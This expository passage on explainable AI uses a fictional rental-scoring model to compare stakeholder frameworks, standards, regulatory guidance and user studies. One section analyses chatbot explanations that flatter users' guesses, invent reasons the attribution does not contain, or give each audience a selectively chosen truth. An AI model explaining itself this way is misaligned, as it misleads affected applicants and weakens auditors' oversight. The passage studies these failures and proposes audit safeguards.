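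The table applies the three schemes to people around the rental model. Most of the entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Person | Tomsett and colleagues | Langer and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creator | Developer, who wants a system that works as intended | Formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning; wants to debug |
| Letting agent | Operator | User, who wants a usable system | Instrumental knowledge of housing; wants to act on the score and justify it |
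| Manager who sets the cut-off | Executor | Deployer, who wants acceptance and legal compliance | Instrumental knowledge of housing; wants to comply with regulations |
| Applicant | Decision-subject | Affected party, who wants fairness | Personal knowledge of her own history; wants to contest |
| Past tenant | Data-subject | No separate class | Personal knowledge of his own records; wants to know how the company uses them |
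| Inspector | Examiner | Regulator, who wants accountability | Formal knowledge of housing law; wants to check compliance |

Sorting people by role is the quickest way to notice that a design has left somebody out, but it is less useful for deciding what to tell that person. The scheme from Suresh and colleagues helps with that, though its nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 combinations, more than anyone can design for.

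Suresh and colleagues also used their scheme to examine whose needs 58 papers on interpretability had served. Of these, 21 discussed debugging or improving a model and 21 discussed justifying decisions. Only 7 discussed contesting a decision and 6 discussed finding out how a system uses one's data, and these mostly argued that the law requires such things rather than developing ways to provide them. At least until 2021, then, the field focused more on the people who build and use systems than on the people affected by their decisions.

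### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, includes the general public, which the two role schemes leave out. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and the institute published the final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), in March 2022. The draft covers robots as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. It names five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a separate scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable).

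Winfield, Booth and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
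| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry-standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help to visualise the log |

Each of the investigators' levels builds on the one before, but a designer can give users a simulation instead of a written manual. The two groups also need information at different times. A user wants to predict what a care robot will do if she falls, while an investigator wants to reconstruct what it has already done.

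When the working group wrote the draft, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Any chatbot will now answer both questions. But the draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and the experiments with hints showed that a language model's explanation can leave out what determined its answer. A system meets each level if the required feature is demonstrably present, so an assessor could award level 3 for a function that runs smoothly but often gives wrong answers, unless the assessor also tests those answers.

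A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so "compliant" alone means very little. Winfield, Booth and colleagues say that designers should report a level for every group, and suggest choosing the levels by the harm a system might do. In one of their fictional examples, a company planning a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals aims for level 3 for investigators. It decides against level 4 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Having to justify stopping at a level seems one of the more useful parts of the scheme.

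The groups fit robots better than they fit scoring systems. For example, a rejected rental applicant doesn't operate the scoring system but is more than a bystander, and there is no scale for her, although there is one for her lawyer.

### What people say they want to know

Another way to find out what people need is to ask them. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated each need as a question that a user might put to a system. They drew up nine types of question, which would look like this for the rental model:

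- *Input*: what data did the company train the model on?
- *Output*: what does 0.52 mean, and what should the agent do with it?
- *Performance*: how often is the model wrong?
- *How*: what does the model take into account in general?
- *Why*: why did this applicant get 0.52?
- *Why not*: why didn't she pass, when her friend did?
- *What if*: what would happen if her income rose?
- *How to be that*: what is the smallest change that would get her accepted?
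- *How to still be this*: how far could an accepted applicant's income fall before the system rejected him?

They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about the questions users of their AI products asked. "Why" often ranked at the top and came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. In such cases the user wants to know why the system did not do what she expected, and common explanation methods answer that question poorly. One designer, whose product predicted clothing sales, complained that LIME would identify the boot cut as the reason a pair of trousers wouldn't sell, but not show whether a skinny cut would sell better.

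Performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. The designers doubted that users without a technical background could do much with an accuracy figure, and thought the useful question was whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose. That is close to what NIST means by interpretability. "What if" and the two "how to" types also ranked low, with only three related questions from users. But few commercial products offered such explanations, and people may not ask for something they have never seen.

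The designers also explained what users did with the answers. For example, a manager using a tool that predicts late deliveries can do nothing if the cause is the weather, but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the nine types covered 124 of them. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time and what other people's experience with it had been.

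These are designers' reports about users, all from one company, so they may reflect what designers notice. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao and several IBM colleagues later built a design method around the questions. For *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath and colleagues (2026) asked readers directly. Thirteen people worked through twelve step-by-step descriptions of someone using a piece of software and wrote down what they wanted explained at each step. All thirteen had technical backgrounds, so their questions may not be the ones an ordinary customer would ask.

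Much of the other interview research comes from medicine. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six of the doctors and nurses said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. One nurse thought a prediction about which bed a patient should have needs less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia. Two said junior staff need explanations more than senior staff. Seven wanted explanations that fit their understanding of the case, and four valued explanations that could either support or challenge their view. These wishes can conflict, since an explanation that fits what a doctor already believes is least likely to make her notice that she is wrong.

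When an explanation is given matters as well as who receives it. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) report Alam's finding that explanations from a simulated diagnostic system affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or its diagnosis was changing. But tailoring can go too far. At workshops on AI for Parkinson's disease, described in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, a technical expert wanted users to understand what data had gone into a model and why. A health professional asked for standardised figures and graphics, so that non-neurologists would not have to interpret a different explanation each time.

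Patients disagree about whether they need to understand AI decisions. Some of those interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* wanted a brief account of how the system works or the chance to ask about its data sources. Others were content to trust their doctors and the regulators. Clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of AI that reads heart recordings, were unsure whether patients wanted explanations. One said that explaining things gives patients more anxiety "nine times out of ten". Most thought patients want an accurate system and a clinician who takes responsibility. Doctors are not neutral judges of how much patients should hear, though they may be right about many patients.

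In finance, *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested explanations that answer the "how to still be this" question, such as "even if you had asked for a smaller loan, the bank would have refused". Participants read 32 fictional loan decisions, chose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to the customer, and preferred the more elaborate kind. But they were judging for an imaginary customer, and someone who has just been refused a loan may care more about whether the bank got her income right.

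Interviews like these can show the range of things people want, but not how common each wish is. Published advice is often more definite. *From Explainability to Action* (2025) recommends a one-paragraph summary or simple dashboard for busy clinicians, plain and empathetic language for patients, and audit trails for administrators. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends showing an endoscopist where the lesion is, giving a pathologist evidence she can trace in the tissue, and telling the patient what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes her options. The advice is sensible, but it rests on what its writers expect each audience to need.

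### Where interests conflict

Even when we know what an audience wants explained, we still have to decide whether it should get that explanation. The rental applicant wants grounds to challenge her rejection, but the company that made the model has reasons to withhold them. The IBM designers had to weigh explanations against the need to protect proprietary data and avoid legal or marketing trouble, and one worried about a product becoming a "victim of trying to be too transparent".

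The worry about trade secrets has some basis. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) warns that several explanations together can expose a system's inner workings even if each one is harmless. The rental model has only four numbers, the constant and the three weights. If each rejection letter stated the exact probability, an applicant could convert it back into a score. Four applicants with sufficiently different files, who knew or guessed the form of the model, could pool their letters and solve for all four numbers.

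Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactual explanations can protect intellectual property because they need not reveal how the model works. With a model this simple, the protection is only partial. Suppose the applicant learns from her letter that either 15 months of rental history or an income-to-rent ratio of 3.44 instead of 2.5 would have been enough. Both changes raise her score by the same amount, so she can work out that a year of history adds as much to her score as an extra 0.75 on the ratio. A competitor would need far more letters to copy a large neural network.

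Companies also fear that people will game a system they understand. Tomsett and colleagues mention this fear among lenders, and Langer and colleagues point out that explaining a low score on a recruitment test could make the test useless. How serious the problem is depends on the input. If the applicant learns that late payments count against her and starts paying her bills on time, the landlord probably gets a better tenant. If she learns that the model uses only phone bills, however, she can pay those and neglect the rest. That is a reason for secrecy, but it is also a sign that the model measures the wrong thing.

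A regulator needs different information from the company or the applicant. Suppose the system rejects a thousand people and truthfully tells each one that they lack a rental history. No single rejection letter shows that most of the thousand are young people or recent immigrants. To see that, the regulator needs records of all decisions, including acceptances, and details of applicants' age and origin, which they may not want to disclose. Conversely, an audit finding that the system treats every group alike doesn't help an applicant whose phone company recorded a late payment by mistake.

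Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access. For example, an inspector could examine the weights in confidence, while the applicant received only the reasons for her own result. This could also protect other tenants' privacy, since telling an applicant "we accepted someone very like you" may reveal private facts about that person. It protects trade secrets fairly well, but the applicant must rely on an inspector who may never look at her case. Tomsett and colleagues also expect the system's owner to decide who sees what, so a company controls the evidence available to its critics unless the law requires otherwise.

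Deployers and users have different interests even when it comes to trust. Deployers want staff to accept a system, and Liao and colleagues found that product teams often worried about users trusting it too little. Users are better off trusting a system only as much as it deserves. Suresh and colleagues found papers in which explanations were meant to persuade the user, but they left that purpose out of their scheme because it was the company's need rather than that of the person receiving the explanation.

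Explanations can also shift responsibility. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* argues that it seems unfair to hold doctors liable for harm caused by a black box's output. A hospital that adds explanations removes that objection and can say the doctor should have spotted the error. Whether she could have spotted it depends on whether the explanation was faithful and whether she had time to read it.

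## How is an explanation fitted to its audience?

Once a designer knows who needs an explanation and what they have to decide, someone still has to write it. NISTIR 8312, a 2021 report for NIST by Phillips and colleagues, provides terms for doing this, and regulators in the UK and North America have published more practical advice.

### Four principles

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that have to be explainable, and accept that some systems don't. The *explanation* principle requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs or for the process behind them. The *meaningful* principle requires that the intended readers understand the explanation. *Explanation accuracy*, their name for faithfulness, requires the explanation to correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works. *Knowledge limits* requires the system to operate only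 under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The unfaithful letter about the rental applicant's weak references could satisfy the first principle, which sets no standard of quality, and the second, which doesn't require an explanation to be true. Only the third principle rules it out. The third principle doesn't require the decision itself to be correct, since a system can explain a bad decision accurately.

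A bird classifier illustrates the fourth principle. If it is given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is badly blurred, it can report that there is a bird but "the image quality is too low to identify it". Both replies explain why the user isn't getting a species name. The rental model has no such safeguard. If an applicant rented for six years abroad and the company's database has no record of it, the formula takes zero years as its input and returns a low probability, with no sign that this result is less reliable than any other. A system that met the fourth principle would report that the records were missing.

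Burt and Hall (2020), in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, suggested that NIST also count "off-label" use as a breach of knowledge limits. An employer's use of the rental scores to screen job applicants would count, even if every score was correct as a rental score.

### Purpose and style

Phillips and colleagues describe explanations by purpose and style. The purpose is the reason somebody wants the explanation, or the question it should answer. Two of the three elements of style are the level of detail, from sparse to extensive, and the format. The format can be a graphic, written or spoken words, or an alert such as a siren, which reaches people who weren't paying attention.

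The remaining element is the degree of interaction. A declarative explanation is fixed in advance, as when a loan system always prints its reasons. In a one-way interaction, the person chooses the question and the system answers it. In a two-way interaction, the system can also prompt the person to clarify their question, or suggest something else to look into.

Phillips and colleagues give the US National Weather Service alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as an example of a sparse explanation. "Tornado Warning" is the explanation, and "Take Action" is what to do about it. The alert omits the reasons for the warning, so they say it isn't very accurate by some measures. They still think it should be brief, because a wide audience has to understand it and act quickly. More detail might help with people who have stopped responding after too many false alarms. An engineer debugging a system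 needs a detailed explanation, with internal steps and technical language, and has time to read it.

The alert leaves out detail, but nothing in it is wrong, so it seems a mistake to call it less accurate. An alert that named the wrong county would be just as short and far more dangerous. A single accuracy score that penalised both omissions and errors would make it hard to tell a good summary from a false one.

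### A procedure

NISTIR 8312 does not arrange its ideas into steps, but a designer can. One workable order is this:

1. *Name the audience and its decision.* "Applicants" is too broad if some want to appeal this week and others want to apply again next year.
2. *Collect its questions.* The best source is several people from the audience. Liao and colleagues' nine types of question are a useful starting list.
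3. *Choose the content.* Each question needs its own calculation. A counterfactual answers "what would have got me accepted?", an attribution answers "what set me apart from other applicants?", and an error rate on similar cases helps an agent decide how much to rely on the score.
4. *Choose the detail and format.* These depend on the reader's knowledge and time, and on whether they will read the explanation at a desk or in the middle of something else.
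5. *Check the result against the model.* The designer treats each sentence as a prediction about the model, changes the inputs accordingly and sees whether the prediction holds.
6. *Test it on real recipients.* They say in their own words what the result means and what they would do next.

Many teams in effect begin at the third step, with whichever attribution method their software includes, and so may answer a question nobody asked.

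The fifth step is easy for the rental formula but hard for a black box. Burt and Hall, who ran a law firm specialising in AI, told NIST that lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation method that regulators would then reject. They asked for official advice on measuring accuracy and suggested three methods. A company can run its explanation method on simulated data where it already knows what drives the outcome, compare the explanations with those from an older, more transparent model, or make small changes to the model or data and see whether the explanations change wildly. The final NIST report reviews many published tests but does not prescribe one.

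For the last step, Phillips and colleagues offer a useful standard from their discussion of how people explain things to each other. An explanation is meaningful if its audience reaches the conclusion the explainer intended and agrees on what that conclusion is. Human experts often fail to meet this standard. Phillips and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that most types of explanation of forensic evidence in court were misleading or prone to confuse juries. The forensic scientists presumably thought they were being clear, so a designer's own opinion of the wording isn't enough.

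If the test leads to a rewrite, the new wording has to go through the fifth step again. This is easy to forget because the person who makes a letter friendlier often can't run the model.

### What regulators advise

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. They issued it in May 2020, according to SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). *Part 2* of the guidance describes it as good practice, not a statutory code.

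ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation. For the rental applicant, a *rationale* explanation covers why the company rejected her, and a *responsibility* explanation covers who built and runs the system and whom to ask for a human review. A *data* explanation would identify the phone company as the source of the late-payment data. A *fairness* explanation covers whether people like her got the same result, a *safety and performance* explanation covers how reliable the model is, and an *impact* explanation covers what the decision may do to her and to society. Each type has a process side, about how the organisation designed and governs the system, and an outcome side, about the particular decision.

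The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* sets out six tasks: choose which types of explanation to prioritise, collect and prepare data with explanation in mind, build the system so that staff can extract the information needed for an explanation, translate the model's reasoning into everyday reasons, train the staff who will use the results, and decide how to present the explanation. The second task happens before there is a model to explain. If the rental company had stored only the number of late payments, nobody could later tell the applicant that her late payment was for a phone bill.

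ICO's *Task 6* recommends presenting explanations in layers, so that the reader first sees the ones that matter most and can open others if she wants them. It also recommends giving some information before the decision. In its example of AI-assisted cancer detection, a patient can learn in advance who is responsible for the diagnosis and which of her data the system will use, but she can find out only afterwards whether the system's output makes sense in her case.

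In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency (MHRA, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, 2024). FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* organises them under who, why, what, where, when and how. The principles define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to its audiences. A device's "logic" is information about how it reached a result, and explainability is how well someone can explain that logic in a way people understand.

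The regulators want manufacturers to explain a device's logic when it is available and easily understood. A device without such an explanation can therefore still meet their definition of transparency if users learn what it is for, how well it performs, how it is known to fail and which patients the data represented poorly. This information helps a doctor decide whether to rely on the device. Knowing that the developers had data on very few patients like hers, for example, may help her more than a saliency map. The same information is less useful to a rejected applicant, who wants to know about her own case.

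| Step | Phillips and colleagues | ICO and the Turing Institute | Medical device principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience and decision | Audience and purpose | Sector, impact, data, urgency and audience | Users, patients, and others who make decisions about the device |
| Questions | Depend on the reader's purpose | Talk to customers if possible | Involve relevant parties throughout the design |
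| Content | Evidence or reasons for outputs or processes | Six types, usually with rationale and responsibility first | Use, performance, risks and limits; logic when available |
| Detail and format | Detail, interaction and format | Layers, and a conversation with a person | Suitable detail, at the right point in the workflow |
| Check against the model | Explanation accuracy | Tools for black boxes must be reliable and accurate | A clear and accurate description of the device |
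| Test on recipients | Reviews methods from research | Not one of the six tasks | Repeated design and validation |

The ICO is reviewing its 2020 guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It also consulted on draft guidance about automated decision-making from 31 March to 29 May 2026. ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, had listed the final version for spring 2026. Regulations that came into force on 12 May require the Information Commissioner to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described both the guidance and the code as forthcoming.

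The draft is more specific about what to tell people than the 2020 guidance. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the example of someone refused a loan, who might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. A general notice about how the system works is not a substitute for this information.

Medical device regulators have mostly supplemented the 2024 principles with further documents. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, includes advice on testing usability and an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's planned guidance, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027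 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. British rules may change because the UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### One rejection, five readers

The rental rejection shows what the procedure produces. All five versions below describe the same fictional decision. The developer's version is the shortest:

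> The inputs are 0 for history, 2.5 for ratio and 1 for late payments. The score is −1 + 0 + 2.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.525. This is below the cut-off of 0.70, which needs a score of 0.847. Relative to the average applicant, history contributes −2.4 to the score, ratio −0.4 and late payments −0.45.

The explanation given to the developer leaves out what the probability means for a landlord and what the applicant can do. That is acceptable while the developer is only checking whether the software worked. If she also has to decide whether a phone bill is a sensible way to judge a tenant, she needs to know about housing.

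The letting agent has to decide whether to go along with the result:

> The model estimates this applicant's chance of being a good tenant at about 50 per cent, and we require 70. She has never rented before, and her record shows one late payment, for a phone bill. She would have passed without the late payment, so could you please check it with her? The model doesn't use references, savings or a guarantor. If you think these should change the result, you can send the file to the lettings manager, who can overrule it.

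The agent's explanation leaves out the weights, which she couldn't change anyway. It includes a list of what the model ignores and the name of the person who can act on it, neither of which the developer gets.

An auditor needs to reconstruct the decision and compare it with others:

> The model is a logistic regression with three inputs. The attached file contains its weights, its training data and all earlier versions. The lettings manager chose the cut-off of 0.70. This applicant scored 0.525, and rerunning the model on her inputs gives the same figure. The phone company reported the late payment, and our staff did not verify it. The file also lists every decision from the past year, including acceptances, with applicants' ages and nationalities where they gave them.

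This version contains no advice and hardly any interpretation, because an auditor should judge for herself whether 0.70 is a reasonable cut-off, and the company's interpretation could make that harder. But she does need the acceptances to compare groups.

The applicant's letter takes the most work:

> We have turned down your application. A computer model scored it on three things: how long you have rented, how your income compares with the rent, and late payments. You have not rented before, and your record shows one late payment, for a phone bill. Without the late payment, you would have passed. If it is a mistake and you tell us, we will score your application again. If it is correct, either 15 months of renting or an income of three and a half times the rent would have been enough, with everything else the same. You can write to the address below to send us more information, ask for a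 person to review the decision, or challenge it.

The letter omits the probability, the weights and the comparison with the average applicant. None would help her decide whether to correct the record, challenge the decision or try again later. An applicant who wants these details should be able to get at least the probability in a second layer of the explanation.

A journalist is writing about the system, so her version doesn't mention this applicant at all, which also protects the applicant's privacy:

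> The company accepts applicants if its model gives them at least a 70 per cent chance of being good tenants. The model uses rental history, income and late payments. A first-time renter with no late payments needs an income of about 2.3 times the rent. Someone with four years of rental history and no late payments passes at any income. The company has not checked whether it rejects young people or recent immigrants more often than others.

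The fourth sentence follows from the formula, because four years of history bring the score to 1.4 before income is counted, so a person with no income would pass. None of the other four versions reveals this serious defect, although the auditor could work it out from the weights. Explaining the policy to an outsider can reveal a fault that nobody notices while explaining one case.

### When does a simplification become a falsehood?

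Phillips and colleagues illustrate tailoring with a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and differently again to her parents. They accept that some readers may have no use for a detailed explanation, even an accurate one, and that a simple explanation may be clear but incomplete, so they allow "flexibility" in how people measure accuracy. Without some limit, a company could use that flexibility to excuse inaccurate explanations.

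A workable rule is that a simplification is false if a reader who takes it literally would expect the model to do something it doesn't do, and this affects her decision. In the rental letter, even a small error can mislead. The applicant needed an income of about 3.44 times the rent. "Three and a half times" is less exact, but anyone who follows it passes. "3.4 times" is closer to the true figure, yet an applicant with that income gets a probability of 0.694 and a second rejection. "About a year of renting" is also misleading, because a full year brings her probability only to 0.67.

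The limit depends on the reader. The journalist can safely print that a first-time renter with no late payments needs "about 2.3 times the rent". The same words would be bad advice in a letter to such a renter, because with exactly 2.3 times the rent his score is 0.698.

Omissions are harder to judge. "We rejected you because you have never rented before" is true, but the applicant may conclude that nothing else mattered and never check the phone bill. Phillips and colleagues cite Gilpin and colleagues, who allow explanations to trade completeness for ease of understanding as long as they don't obscure a system's key limitations. They also cite Weller, who thinks a faithful explanation must not hide important details and compares this requirement to a witness's oath to tell the whole truth. A designer can test whether an omitted fact is important by adding it back and seeing whether readers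 would act differently. They would if told about the phone bill, but almost certainly not if told that income has a weight of 0.8.

One objection is that designers can't foresee every decision their audience will face. The applicant might be planning to apply again jointly with a friend, and would then need to know how the company combines two incomes. Layers help because she can still find the facts that the first layer omits. But a misleading first layer will still mislead the many people who stop there.

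The five versions are consistent with each other, and anyone can check every number in them against the same formula, but they are not all summaries of one longer text. Shortening the developer's list of contributions would not produce the applicant's sentence about the late payment, because attributions and counterfactuals answer different questions. The auditor's and journalist's versions also contain facts about the company that are not in the calculation.

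The map comparison fits even less well when a model has no simple pattern to summarise. Suppose late payments counted only against people with less than two years of rental history. "Late payments lower your score" would then be false for long-standing tenants. The writer could add the exception, but a large neural network may have thousands of them. She can still say something true about one case, or report how often a general statement holds, but she can't promise a short, true and complete description, because there may not be one.

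Different people can receive different explanations of the same system that are all true and do not contradict each other. Ensuring this requires checking each explanation separately.

### Explanations that answer back

In 2021, Phillips and colleagues wrote of explanations that work like a conversation, "To our knowledge, two-way interactions do not yet exist." Any chatbot can now hold such a conversation, asking what a user means and suggesting further questions. Whether its replies are true depends on where it gets its facts, and designers have tried several ways of supplying them.

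*TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model mainly to understand the question. Suppose the applicant types, "What if the phone bill was a mistake?" The system translates this into a formal command to take her file, set late payments to zero and run the rental model again. It runs the command, gets 0.73, and puts the result into a prepared sentence, so the language model may misread the question but doesn't make up the answer. For questions about which inputs mattered, the system can compare several attribution methods and use the one that does best on a test of faithfulness.

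*Explingo* (2024), by Zytek, Pido and colleagues, starts with a finished SHAP explanation and has a language model, the Narrator, turn it into a short narrative. A few examples show the Narrator the style that a particular audience wants. A second component, the Grader, also uses a language model, and scores each narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Accuracy here means agreement with the SHAP values, so if these misdescribe the model being explained, a narrative can get full marks and still be wrong. The Grader therefore covers only part of the fifth step in the procedure.

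When a chatbot explains its own answers, the explanation usually isn't based on a separate calculation, so it can have the same gaps as the explanations in the experiments with hints.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues go further and propose that a language model should actively help a person understand it during a conversation. The model would estimate what the person already knows and adapt its explanations to that, and the person would in turn come to understand the model better. If the applicant asked what an income-to-rent ratio was, for example, the system would use plainer words from then on and might check that she had understood the figure of three and a half times the rent. They hope that models could eventually teach people ideas that no human has had.

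The most practical benefit of a conversation is that the explainer can test each reader's understanding. A letter tested on thirty people can still confuse the next reader, whereas a chatbot can ask her what she plans to do and correct a misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may give up completeness for interaction, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work on a model that might be deceptive. They also acknowledge that it is hard to evaluate, because each person's replies shape the explanation and two people will never receive quite the same one.

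### What can go wrong with machine tailoring

A language model that rewrites an attribution may add reasons that the attribution doesn't contain. Given "rental history: −2.4", it could write that the applicant "has not shown that she can pay rent on time". The formula contains nothing about paying rent on time, though the sentence sounds like a fair paraphrase. The danger is greatest for readers who can't read the attribution themselves, because they most need the help and can't spot the addition. A company can reduce the risk by giving the language model a fixed list of facts and running the rental model to check any claim about what would change the result.

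Flattery is a problem because users often include their own theory in the question. One applicant asks, "It was the phone bill, wasn't it?" and another with an identical file asks, "It's because I'm young, isn't it?" A flattering chatbot would agree with both and, as in the experiments with preference cues, might not say why. The rental model doesn't use age, so the accurate reply to the second applicant is that her age played no direct part, although young people have had less time to build up a rental history. A chatbot may also soften bad news by saying "you came very close", which is poor guidance for someone who scored 0.52 when the cut-off is 0.70.

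A chatbot can also give different people different explanations of the same decision. It might tell the landlord that the applicant pays late and tell the applicant that she lacks experience. Each statement has some basis in the file, but if the two people compared them, they would reasonably wonder which was the reason. A company could exploit this by giving each audience the true statement least likely to cause trouble. This is also hard to audit, because a chatbot produces a new explanation in every conversation, whereas standard letters share a template that an auditor can read once.

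The best defence is to keep one record of each decision, with the inputs, the result and the main factors, and to generate every version of the explanation from it. The company can also list facts that no version may omit, such as the late payment without which this applicant would have been accepted, and save the chatbot's conversations. An auditor could then put the same case to the chatbot while posing as a landlord, an anxious applicant and a lawyer, and compare the answers. The ICO draft similarly recommends an audit trail of the key points in how the system reached the underlying decision.

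A system can also be wrong about its user. If it infers from a few spelling mistakes that the applicant can't handle numbers, it may leave out the figure of 15 months and tell her only to gain experience. She won't know that other people get a more detailed explanation. A visible control for the level of detail, with the full version always available, would let her override the system's guess.

Even a truthful and well-adapted chatbot cannot replace contact with a person. The ICO advises that people should be able to discuss an AI-assisted decision with a competent human being. If the applicant proves that she paid her phone bill on time, she needs someone with the authority to correct the file and offer her the flat.

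## Do explanations help people, and does tailoring make them work better?

Researchers have to give explanations to some people, withhold them from others and compare the results to find out whether explanations help, but they seldom do this. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, cites a paper called *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

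### What counts as helping

An explanation of the rental model could help the letting agent in several ways. It could improve her *understanding*, which researchers can test by asking her to predict the model's output for a new applicant. It could make her *decisions* more accurate, so that more of the people she accepts turn out to be good tenants. It could make her *reliance* more appropriate, so that she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. It could also raise her *satisfaction* with the system or her *trust* in it, both of which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.

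A questionnaire is cheap to run but gives researchers little information about the other outcomes. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, warn that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or wrong. Part of this problem is what psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. Mueller and colleagues point out that more explanatory material may increase trust without improving understanding. They also report Alam's finding that explanations of single decisions raised people's immediate satisfaction, while explanations of the whole system affected their final judgement of how well they understood it. The timing of the questionnaire can therefore affect which kind of explanation appears better.

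In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 participants used an AI system that flags toxic internet comments, rated how well they understood it and then took a test on it. Their ratings had practically no correlation with their test scores (0.014). People who felt they understood the system trusted it slightly more (a correlation of 0.20).

What people learn from an explanation also depends on what they assumed beforehand. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked people to guess how an image classifier had labelled 89 pictures, 59 of which it had labelled wrongly. Their theory is that people expect an AI system to decide as they would, and so interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the areas they would have marked themselves. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the guesses participants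 made after seeing the maps.

Accuracy and appropriate reliance can come apart too, as a little arithmetic shows:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose an AI is right 84 per cent of the time. Without an explanation, people follow it in 92 per cent of the cases where it is right, and reach the right answer in 60 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. With an explanation, those figures become 94 and 50 per cent. People's overall accuracy hardly changes, going from 86.9 to 87.0 per cent, but they miss more of the AI's mistakes.

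If the AI is always right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will improve their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Its result therefore can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone notice a mistake.

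### Readable models and apartment prices

Part of Rudin's case for readable models is that people can spot errors in them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ordinary people do so. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York.

In the first experiment, about 1,000 of the 1,250 participants had help from a linear model, and the rest had none. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between those groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the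 price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by that measure they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input black box followed that model's, even though on ordinary apartments they would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients could have noticed this, but they corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the United States, gave the same result.

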